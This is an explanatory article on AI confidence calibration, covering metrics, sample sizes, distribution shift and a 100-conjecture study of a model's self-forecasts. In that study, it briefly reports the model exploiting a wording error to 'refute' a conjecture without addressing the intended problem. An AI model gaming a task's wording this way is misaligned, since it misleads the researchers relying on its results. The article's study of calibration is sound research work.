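# Can AI confidence be trusted in novel situations? Calibration beyond the tested range

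## What does it mean for an AI's confidence to be calibrated?

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities assigned to claims and how often those claims turn out true, over a given set of questions. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and so on. Statisticians developed the idea largly with such forecasts in mind, and *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave a definition that researchers still cite. Researchers now apply the idea to AI systems, especially language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

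A language model can attach a probability to almost any answer. If the model is calibrated, a person who cannot judge the answer can still use that probability to decide how far to rely on it. This would be most useful where other checks are weakest, such as on an unprecedented event or a problem no expert has solved. But a calibration record, which shows how well a system's past probabilities matched outcomes, can only include questions whose answers somebody eventually learned. Whether that record carries over to unprecedented events and unsolved problems depends partly on what calibration is a property of.

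A system is calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the answers to which it gave that probability are correct. In symbols, P(correct | stated p) = p. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) illustrates this with a model that predicts diabetes. If the model gives a probability of 70% for a certain patient profile, about 70 of 100 similar patients should have the disease. Whether it meets this standard depends a good deal on which patients count as similar.

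Calibration is a property of groups of answers. One wrong answer given with 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model should get a fifth of such answers wrong. Calibration also doesn't require high accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are right.

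### How researchers measure it

One made-up set of results is enough to show how the usual measures work. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, as follows.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

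ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here the gaps are 10 and 5 points, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. This model is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%, and the two errors partly cancel in the averages. Its mean confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 74%, so it is overconfident by only 4 points overall. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify that choice.

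The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81. Over the 100 answers the score is 0.194, and lower is better. If the model had stated 80% and 65% instead of 90% and 60%, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but the score would have dropped only to 0.187. That remaining 0.187 comes from not knowing which answers are right, so a poor Brier score is not by itself evidence of poor calibration. A forecaster scored this way has no reason to misstate its probabilities, because the expected score is lowest when they match the true frequencies.

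AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking ability, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting as half. The example has 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 of them and the two tie in 940, so the AUROC is (672 + 470) ÷ 1,924, or about 0.59. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, a model that stated 99% and 98% in place of 90% and 60% would have the same AUROC, but its ECE would triple to about 0.25.

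Weather forecasts show the difference between calibration and ranking ability. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster says 30% every day. Dawid points out that such a forecaster is calibrated without being any good. The ECE is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 because wet and dry days get the same forecast. Suppose a second forecaster says 60% on half the days, of which 60% turn out wet, and 0% on the other half, which all stay dry. The second forecaster is equally calibrated and far more useful, with an AUROC of 0.86 and a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the first.

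A forecaster can also rank events well without being calibrated. One who gives a 90% chance of rain before every wet day and 80% before every dry day ranks the days perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it never rains on the days given 80%. Anyone with a record of the forecasts and outcomes could correct this by reading 90% as "rain" and 80% as "no rain". Dawid describes a milder correction, in which a user who sees that it rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast might treat the next 30% as 20%. Such corrections work as long as the record covers the kind of day being forecast.

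### Where the confidence figure comes from

Human forecasters simply say a number. With a language model there are several numbers to choose from, and they need not agree.

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a probability for the whole answer, which researchers often adjust for length because long answers get tiny products. This is the probability of one particular wording, and a true statement can be worded in many ways. A simpler way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a percentage. Researchers can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree; *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, used five samples. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, as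 *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes, since a model can repeat the same mistake, and a model trained to state its confidence may end up reporting how consistent its answers are. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer will be right. A probe must be trained on questions with known answers.

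None of these is best in every case. In a comparison across seven datasets, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found stated percentages best for one of three models and probes generally best for the other two. Earlier studies disagree on whether token probabilities or stated percentages are better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes some of this disagreement to the measurement method, which can reverse the ranking even when the answers are identical. Ordinary users see only the text, so they have to rely on the stated percentage, and they will have trouble looking up how well calibrated it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documentation for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

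### Calibrated on which questions?

Calibration depends on both the system and the questions it is asked, so a published calibration figure would need to specify the set of questions used. For example, a model that states 80% confidence in every answer could be close to calibrated on routine questions, where it is right 84% of the time, but overconfident on unfamiliar ones, where it is right 44% of the time.

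| Mix of questions | Stated | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% routine, 10% unfamiliar | 80% | 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 44 = 80% | 0 |
| 10% routine, 90% unfamiliar | 80% | 0.1 × 84 + 0.9 × 44 = 48% | 32 points |

The model looks perfectly calibrated on the first mix, but the same model is badly overconfident on the second. It is 4 points underconfident on routine questions and 36 points overconfident on unfamiliar ones, and these errors cancel out in the first mix.

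According to *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, pooling unlike cases can mask variation in performance and bias the result towards the most commonly sampled conditions. For language models, *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes regions of over- and underconfidence that the overall figures don't show. Dawid describes a test that is stricter in principle. It compares forecasts with outcomes on any selection of days, provided that the rule for selecting a day uses only what the forecaster could know beforehand. The 80% model fails this test if we select only the unfamiliar questions.

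Dawid's proviso affects how to interpret results on hard benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, limited to ones that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports that at launch, accuracy was below 10% and calibration error, measured with a root-mean-square variant of ECE, was above 80%. Some of that error must come from the selection, since even a calibrated model will look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The effect should be weaker for later models that were not used in the screening. Errors have fallen, but by late 2026 the two highest-scoring models still had errors of 39% and 20%, at accuracies of 54.8% and 46.5%.

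A model that states 80% confidence on every question exaggerates a real tendency for confidence to vary too little with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found a mean confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. One test varied only the difficulty of a single type of question. The model had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, then state the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability came from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the real figure was 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, they stated 80.5%, while the real figure was 92.0%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but by much too little. The confidence of the reasoning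 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tracked difficulty much better than that of the others.

Evidence from newer models suggests that subtracting a fixed amount from every stated confidence would not work, because the gap between confidence and accuracy varies from model to model. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports results on an unusual task, naming the author of a piece of writing. Claude Opus 5.5 stated an average confidence of 14.9% and was right 16.9% of the time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% and was right 5% of the time. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 97.1% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.3%.

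A model's accuracy depends on the conditions as well as the questions. In a separate test of 41 financial questions, Sánchez hid the relevant files among irrelevant ones, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 67.5% on the same questions. The test was small and run by a single author at a company, but Gemini's record with tidy files would clearly have been a poor guide to its accuracy with untidy ones.

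### When the mix shifts

Machine-learning researchers call cases off-distribution when they differ in mix or kind from those a system was trained or tested on, and in-distribution otherwise. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale demonstration that calibration gets worse off-distribution. It tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures and ran similar tests on text and advertising data. With every method, the uncertainty estimates got worse as the test data became less like the training data, and better calibration on in-distribution data did not usually carry over.

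*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image classifiers are underconfident on familiar pictures and often become better calibrated on shifted ones. Shift still raises confidence relative to accuracy, but because these models start out underconfident, the rise can bring the two closer together. Correcting the underconfidence on familiar data first removes this advantage. Under the most severe distortions, one model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.034 higher with a standard correction than without it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tried the same correction on models that read satellite images, and under heavy cloud the ECE barely changed, from 0.400 to 0.403.

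The evidence for language models is mixed. The training method in *CALIBER* (2026), which uses mathematics problems, also reduced calibration error on science and trivia questions, though visible gaps remained. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* found that on much harder biomedical questions, confidence no longer ranked right answers above wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.5). This is worse than ordinary overconfidence, because reinterpreting the scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones when both come with the same confidence.

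### Three kinds of novel situation

In all these experiments, someone had the correct answers and could measure how much calibration worsened. A novel situation is one so unlike the tested cases that it is unclear whether the test results apply. In the example above, the user would know neither the 44% figure nor whether the question belongs with the unfamiliar ones.

Unprecedented events, such as a war between two nuclear powers that have never fought, are one kind of novel situation. The outcome eventually becomes known, but there is no set of similar past cases to check a stated 5% against. Frontier research is another kind. Nobody knows the answer when the AI states its confidence, though a proof or an experiment may later settle it. Stated confidence can be very far from the actual success rate here. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and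 colleagues, 2026), a model gave itself a 62% chance on average of resolving open conjectures and resolved 10%. Superhuman tasks are those whose results people cannot reliably judge to be right or wrong, even with effort, so the ground truth (the correct answer or actual outcome used to score a claim) may never become available. These kinds overlap. A research result too intricate for any expert to check is both frontier research and a superhuman task, unless a computer can check it.

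## Why is calibration hardest to test in novel situations?

Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, so their calibration records grow quickly. Unprecedented events, frontier research and superhuman tasks supply results slowly or not at all. The resulting difficulty fits into a short argument:

1. Estimating calibration takes many cases with known answers.
2. The cases must be of the same kind as those where people will rely on the confidence, unless some further assumption links the two.
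3. Novel situations supply few such cases, or none.
4. So nobody can measure calibration in a novel situation from results alone, and any claim about it depends on a further assumption.

A model could be perfectly calibrated on unsolved problems without anyone being able to show it. The difficulty of testing calibration in novel situations therefore doesn't imply that models are miscalibrated there. Anyone who says that a model must be overconfident in those situations needs a further assumption too.

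### How many cases does an estimate take?

Suppose a model states 90% confidence and really is right 90% of the time on questions of that kind. The share it gets right in any one test will still vary by chance. If the true accuracy is μ and the test has n answers, the variance of that share is μ(1 − μ)/n, and in about 95% of tests the share will be within 1.96 × √(μ(1 − μ)/n) of μ. Solving for n gives the number of resolved cases (answers that somebody has marked right or wrong) needed for a margin of error m:

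n = 1.96² × μ(1 − μ) ÷ m²

| Confidence level | Margin | Resolved cases | Expected errors if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 384 | 192 |
| 90% | 5 points | 138 | 14 |
| 99% | 1 point | 380 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 points | 3,838 | 4 |

Checking a 90% confidence level to within 5 points takes about 140 cases, and checking 99% to within 1 point takes about 380. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* uses the same variance formula and samples 100 answers to each question, which leaves a margin of about 6 points at 90%. Checking five levels (50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%) to within 5 points each would take about 1,460 cases. Collecting that many is very hard in almost any new situation, though easy with a large benchmark.

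The figure for 99% is optimistic, because the formula works poorly near 0% and 100%. A model that was wrong 2% of the time, twice as often as it stated, would still have about a one in eight chance of making four or fewer errors in 380 answers and therefore looking calibrated. For testing a model that predicts patients' outcomes, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events (deaths, for example) and ideally 200 or more. If we treat errors as the events, a model that is wrong 1% of the time would need about 10,000 answers to produce 100 of them. Small tests can also make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, a guide for medical researchers, shows 100 calibration curves, each from a random sample of 100 hypothetical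 patients. The curves vary widely, although the predictions are well calibrated in the whole population.

These counts apply to a few fixed confidence levels. Guaranteeing a low calibration error across the whole scale is much harder, since a model could be well calibrated at 90% and badly off at 91%. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) needed about 10 million cases to certify the error to within one or two hundredths, using what they believe is the best available method. The usual binned estimate did very well on three of their four artificial examples but failed completely on the fourth, even with more data. Most people will accept the binned estimate in practice, but it depends on true accuracy changing smoothly enough with stated confidence.

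A very confident system often has no failures on record. Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have never seen, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the "rule of three" for it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After n cases without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. This limit is the failure rate p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. After 300 successes and no failures, the failure rate could still be 1%. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability in this way would take 3,000 successes in a row.

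Statisticians disagree about how to use this limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious bounds can backfire when they feed into later decisions, and recommend using everything else known about the risk. That other knowledge matters more as the record gets shorter. Two standard "neutral" starting assumptions (a uniform prior and a Jeffreys prior) give average failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17% after 300 successes. With no cases, both give 50%, which only reflects the starting assumption. An engineer who understands why a system works may reasonably start from a different assumption, but the estimate for a new kind of case then rests on that understanding and not on a calibration record.

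All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred questions that are variations on 30 problems may provide little more information than 30 questions would, because a model that answers one variation correctly will probably get the others right too. The standard formulas are therefore more likely to understate the number of cases needed than to overstate it.

### What do novel situations lack?

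There are no past cases of an unprecedented event to test a model on, and its outcome adds only one. Suppose one model gave a war a 5% chance, another gave it 10%, and the war did not happen. That outcome multiplies the odds in favor of the first model by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the war did happen, the odds would shift by a factor of two towards the second model, which is still weak evidence about how either model would do next time.

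One could pool the 5% forecasts for different kinds of unprecedented events, such as a first war between two countries and a first default by a government. About 1,800 resolved forecasts would be enough to check that level to within 1 percentage point. But the pooled rate could be close to 5% even if the forecasts were too low for wars and too high for defaults.

In frontier research, answers are often slow and expensive to get. An experiment may take years, and by then newer models will probably have replaced the one being tested. The easier questions are also likely to be settled first, so early results may make the model look better than it is, and the accepted answers are sometimes wrong. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check a formal proof soon after a model writes it. Khaitan and colleagues were able to measure the gap between confidence and success on open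 conjectures, and novel test cases in mathematics may become steadily less scarce.

Superhuman tasks, by contrast, may have thousands of relevant cases but no reliable grader. Collecting more cases doesn't help if graders keep making the same mistakes, because those errors don't average out.

### When do old results carry over?

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, that the cases must be of the same kind. This doesn't require them to be identical, and statisticians have worked out conditions under which results from one set of cases apply to another.

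The easiest change to handle is one in which only the mix of cases changes. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. Questions of some kinds become more common, but the link between question and answer stays the same. Take the model from earlier that states 80% on everything and is right on 84% of routine questions and 44% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose the old test had 900 routine questions and 100 unfamiliar ones, and the new workload will be 10% routine and 90% unfamiliar. We can give each routine result a weight of 0.1/0.9 and each unfamiliar result a weight of 0.9/0.1:

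(756 × 1/9 + 44 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = 48%

This is the correct accuracy for the new workload, and we calculated it without any new answers. We only needed to know the new mix and which kind each question was. Pampari and Ermon proved a general version of this, in which the weight for each old case is its probability under the new mix divided by its probability under the old one. In one of their artificial examples, a classifier was calibrated on the old data, but nearly 100% of the new cases to which it gave a 70–80% probability of being positive were positive. Reweighting the old data brought it close to perfect calibration on the new data, although the researchers knew the exact weights and did not have to estimate them.

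The method has a cost in precision, which depends on how well the old test covered the cases that are now common.

| Unfamiliar questions among 1,000 in the old test | Margin of error for the new workload | Equivalent number of equally weighted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 9 points | 123 |
| 10 | about 28 points | 12 |
| 0 | no estimate | 0 |

The second and third rows assume the same new workload. In the last row, calculating the weight for unfamiliar questions would require dividing by zero. The old results would provide no information about those questions, however many routine ones the test included.

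Reweighting works only if the old data include every kind of case in the new mix and the link between question and answer stays the same. *JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) relies on the same two conditions for its guarantees about prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value at least a chosen share of the time.

The second condition can fail even when no new kind of case appears. A diabetes model may be given the same patient profiles as before, but if a new drug halves the number of such patients who develop the disease, the old outcomes will be misleading. Reweighting can't detect this, because the inputs look the same. Unprecedented events seem especially likely to violate the condition, since people often call an event unprecedented because they think the old patterns no longer hold.

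### What follows without a further assumption?

It would be convenient if a clever enough method could manage with weaker conditions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved limits on this. They considered a learner that has examples with answers from an old source and examples without answers from a new one. It must produce a classifier that works on the new source. They examined three assumptions:

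- The old and new inputs are similar, by a particular measure of distance.
- Some single classifier, from a limited set known to the learner, does well on both.
- The link between input and answer is unchanged.

Earlier work had shown that the first two assumptions together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the third plus only one of the others is not enough, whatever the learning method. However many examples the learner gets, some assignment of the new answers satisfies both assumptions and gives the learner at least a 50% chance of being wrong on half or more of the new cases.

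The proof uses points on a line. The old examples are at odd-numbered points and all have the answer 0. The new examples are at even-numbered points. Odd and even points alternate closely, so the two sets are very similar by the chosen measure of distance. But the new examples could all have the answer 0 or all have the answer 1. Both possibilities fit everything the learner has seen, and both keep the link between points and answers unchanged, because no point appears in both sets. Whatever classifier the learner chooses, its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%.

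In this example, the old data contain none of the new points, so the first condition for reweighting also fails. But Ben-David and colleagues note that the outcome would be the same if the missing points had a very small weight in the old data. A kind of case that almost never turns up in a test is therefore nearly as big a problem as one that is absent.

They also show that reweighting can succeed or fail on data that look the same to the learner. The learner may only use simple cut-off rules, which give the answer 1 below some point and 0 above it. The old examples cover the whole line, and nearly all have the answer 1. The exceptions lie in a stretch just before a small piece at the right-hand end, and the new examples all come from that small piece. If their answers match the old answers there, ordinary learning gets every new case wrong and reweighting gets nearly every one right. If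 the new answers are reversed, the two methods' results swap. Only the new answers, which the learner doesn't have, could show which method to use.

These theorems are about learning a classifier. Applying them to calibration checks is an inference, but it seems a safe one, because an overseer who has answers to the old questions but not the new ones is in the same position as the learner. If a model states 90% confidence for each even point that the answer is 1, it is right on all of them under one possibility and on none under the other, and the overseer cannot determine from the old answers which possibility is true.

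The results describe the worst case, so they are limited evidence about ordinary practice. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that people, animals and machines often do transfer what they have learned, and real questions rarely alternate like the odd and even points. The theorems rule out a guarantee without a suitable assumption. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner later showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be new cases without answers, which are usually much easier to collect.

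### How far can multicalibration go?

The best positive result we have found concerns multicalibration, a property that researchers first studied as a way to make predictions fair to different groups of people. A multicalibrated predictor is unbiased in every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. In the version that Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use, a predictor p̃ satisfies

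|E[c(X) × (Y − p̃(X))]| ≤ α

for every function c in a chosen collection. Here X is what is known about a case, Y is the outcome, c sets how heavily each case counts, and α is a small tolerance. (This is a weaker form, often called multiaccuracy. The stronger form also requires agreement at each level of prediction within a group.) An algorithm searches for a group where the predictions are off on average, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more.

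The model that always states 80% would fail this test for unfamiliar questions. The correction would change its confidence to 44% on those and 84% on routine ones, and its average confidence would then match its accuracy under any mix of the two. This is the main idea behind "universal adaptability". A new population with a different mix is equivalent to some weighting of the old one. If that weighting is in the collection, the algorithm checked it before anyone knew which population would come next. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate has at most α more error than one from reweighting the old data specifically for the new population, plus a term for how badly the collection fits the actual shift.

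The method was tested by using one US health survey to estimate 15-year death rates in another. The rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, so carrying over the old rate gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. Reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points, and the multicalibrated predictor reduced it to 0.5. Most of the improvement came from having a prediction model at all, since an ordinary one without multicalibration had an error of 1.1 points. The benefit was clearer in some subgroups. Among people aged 18 to 24, the error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8, but the true death rate in that group was only 2.2%, so even the better estimate was far off in relative terms.

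The guarantee has the same two conditions as reweighting. The link between X and Y must stay the same, and the shift must be close to one that the collection covers. In a second experiment, on voter turnout, Kim and colleagues made the shifts increasingly extreme. A version of the predictor that checked groups defined by decision trees did well when the shift also had the form of a decision tree, but made considerable errors when it didn't. The guarantee also covers averages over a population, so we can't use it to decide whether to trust any particular answer.

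Choosing a very large collection of groups would cover more shifts, but it takes more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that even estimating the multicalibration error to within ε requires a number of cases that grows at least in proportion to √d/ε², where d reflects how rich the collection is. Halving ε therefore quadruples this minimum. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to some changes in the link between inputs and answers by using both to define groups, but someone still has to choose the groups in advance. Multicalibration seems very useful for new mixes of known kinds of cases, but much less useful for a kind that the old data never included.

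### Is any situation really novel?

An obvious objection is that the argument depends on what counts as a new kind of case, and any case can be described as either new or familiar. A question about treating a rare disease in children may never have come up before, but models have answered many thousands of other medical questions. A first war between two nuclear powers might also be a war between neighbors or an escalation of a border dispute. Depending on the description chosen, the argument could apply to everything, including tomorrow's weather, or to nothing.

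Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that we can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change depending on how we classify it. He argues that the problem affects not only those who define probability as frequency, as many people think, but also versions of the other main interpretations, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief.

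Calibration records also have the reference class problem. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its answers about treatments, 75% of its answers about children and 60% of its answers about rare diseases. If a doctor asks how to treat a child with a rare disease, and the record has no question that is all three, it isn't clear which figure the doctor should use. Using the narrowest possible class doesn't work. As Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, we can't estimate Alice's chance of dying this year from people identical to her in every way, because there aren't any.

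Roth and Tolbert also offer a partial solution for two models that fit all the data examined so far but often disagree. They split the disagreements into cases where the first model gives a noticeably higher probability than the second and cases where it gives a noticeably lower one. At least one of these groups must be reasonably large, and the two models can't both be right on average in that group. The outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong, and correcting it makes it more accurate. Repeating this process brings the models into closer agreement. In their example, at most about 34,000 cases are needed to make two fairly accurate models agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases.

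This is a good answer for hospitals and insurers, who make many similar predictions and learn the outcomes, so they can let data decide which classifications matter. But Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that the problem remains for a single prediction, and the procedure requires outcomes from the cases where the models disagree. If two models disagree only about superhuman tasks, nobody has reliable outcomes to settle the disagreement. The objection is therefore much weaker for predictions like tomorrow's weather, but it still applies to novel situations where reliable outcomes are unavailable.

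A better reply is that novelty can be a matter of degree, with old results losing value gradually as cases become less like the tested ones. In the reweighting example, 1,000 old results were worth about 123 new ones for one new workload, 12 when the old test had fewer unfamiliar questions, and none when it had no such questions. More generally, Pampari and Ermon's bound on the variance of reweighted estimates increases as the old and new mixes become less alike. Treating novelty this way answers the objection that the argument proves too much, since it implies only slight doubt about tomorrow's weather.

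It still requires judgment. Measuring the distance between two sets of questions requires a description of them, and a question can be close to the old ones in topic but far from them in the reasoning it requires. The odd and even points were very close by the chosen measure but could still have had opposite answers. So we would revise the second premise to say that old cases count for less as they become less similar to the new ones in the respects that affect whether the model is right. The further assumption specifies which respects those are.

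Researchers can look for evidence for such an assumption by leaving out one kind of question, predicting the model's calibration on it from its calibration on the others, and checking the prediction. If the predictions were accurate for many different kinds, that would be some reason to expect the method to work for a new one. The strength of that reason would depend on whether the new kind differs from the old ones in roughly the ways they differ from each other.

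## How reliable is AI confidence on open research problems?

Open mathematical conjectures allow a fairly direct test of AI confidence in frontier research, because a computer can check the proofs. Khaitan and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra this way in August 2026. They considered this OpenAI model better at mathematics than Anthropic's Claude Fable. They chose geometric analysis, which applies differential equations to curved shapes, because some of them work in that field and could judge the results.

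### The 100-conjecture study

The researchers asked the model to list 100 open conjectures that it was at least 50% confident of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. They wanted 50 obscure and 50 moderately well-known conjectures so that the model would not pick only easy ones. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success between 50% and 99%. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 until September 1, with access to the research literature and mathematical software. A solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it. Every accepted solution also passed Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, although Lean verifies only the proof of a statement's formal version.

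The researchers excluded 13 of the 100 problems from their main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, including five that the model had wrongly listed as open. Three did not pose a clear true-or-false question. In the other two, the model exploited an error in the wording. One of these conjectures mistakenly allowed a parameter to be zero, in which case the equation imposes no condition, so the model could refute the statement without addressing the intended problem.

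On the other 87, the model's average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes. It resolved nine, or 10.3%, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5%.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
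| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band, and its expected calibration error was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting 10% every time would have scored about 0.093, though we know only in hindsight that 10% was the right number. The exclusions hardly affect the result. With all 100 conjectures and all 13 of the model's answers included, the average stated probability was 62.4% and the success rate was 13%.

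Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a proof. It gave one conjecture a 90% chance, then reduced it to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. It gave another an 85% chance, then reduced it to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities, which it also left open. The model seems to have been good at spotting a promising approach but bad at estimating the chance that the last step would work.

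These were forecasts of the model's own future success, which differ from confidence in an answer it has already given. Whether such a forecast comes true depends partly on how much is spent on the attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports results on a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The newer GPT-6 Astra disproved one of them in two of four attempts, and those two cost $405 and $1,384. The benchmark's limit was $300 per attempt, so the official result for that conjecture is a failure. A stated 60% chance of "resolving" it would be hard to score unless someone had set the budget beforehand.

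Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not specify the prompts, the number of attempts or the computing effort for each conjecture, and that the model's original list was based on several weeks of work rather than one or two sessions. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain. More effort would probably have produced more than nine solutions, but matching the forecasts would have required six times as many.

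### Did the selection of problems create the gap?

The model picked the conjectures it was most confident about, but this selection would not make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Dropping everything below 50% reduces the number of conjectures in the test, but it doesn't change the share that a calibrated model resolves among those it gave a 60% or 80% chance. Dawid's stricter test allows this kind of selection, but not the kind used for Humanity's Last Exam.

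The study measures overconfidence about the problems that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra recommends, not about open problems in general. The model may be underconfident about the conjectures it left off the list, so an average over all the conjectures could hide the overconfidence found in the recommended ones. The recommended problems probably matter more to a mathematician deciding what to work on.

The request may have raised the model's stated probabilities. A model with 30 good candidates would have had to return a short list or overstate its confidence in the other 70. Nearly half of the 87 conjectures were in the lowest band, as one would expect if the model was filling out the list. And because no stated probability was below 50%, a 10% success rate guarantees a gap of at least 40 points between confidence and success. But this explanation is less convincing for the conjectures rated well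 above the threshold. The model gave 26 conjectures a chance of 70% or more, with an average of 76%, and resolved six of them, or 23%.

### How useful was the ranking?

The probabilities were much better as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714 (0.5 is chance). Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model resolved four of the 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%), a 3.3-fold difference. With the cutoff at 70%, the top 26 conjectures included six of the nine successes. If the pattern is real, a mathematician with time to pursue only 30% of the list would have done much better using the model's ratings than choosing at random.

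Nine successes are too few to establish that the ratings predicted success. If the ratings were unrelated to success, four or more of the nine would still fall among the 17 highest-rated conjectures about 7% of the time. The successes also weren't independent, since one argument resolved two linked conjectures and another resolved three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for related problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance. Eight of the nine successes were among the obscure conjectures, so the study provides almost no evidence about how well the ratings rank the better-known ones. The ratings could also look more accurate than they were if copies of the model worked longer on the highly rated conjectures, because the extra effort would have made success on them more likely.

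Even if we accept the ranking, it would not have made the stated probabilities accurate. Replacing each probability with the share of conjectures actually resolved in its band lowers the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.083, but a constant forecast of 10% already lowers it to 0.093. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from correcting the overall level of the probabilities, and very little from knowing which conjectures were more promising. A user would have needed results from similar conjectures to make that correction in advance.

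### Is this just what happens on hard tasks?

Psychologists have long known that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in the 11 language models described earlier.

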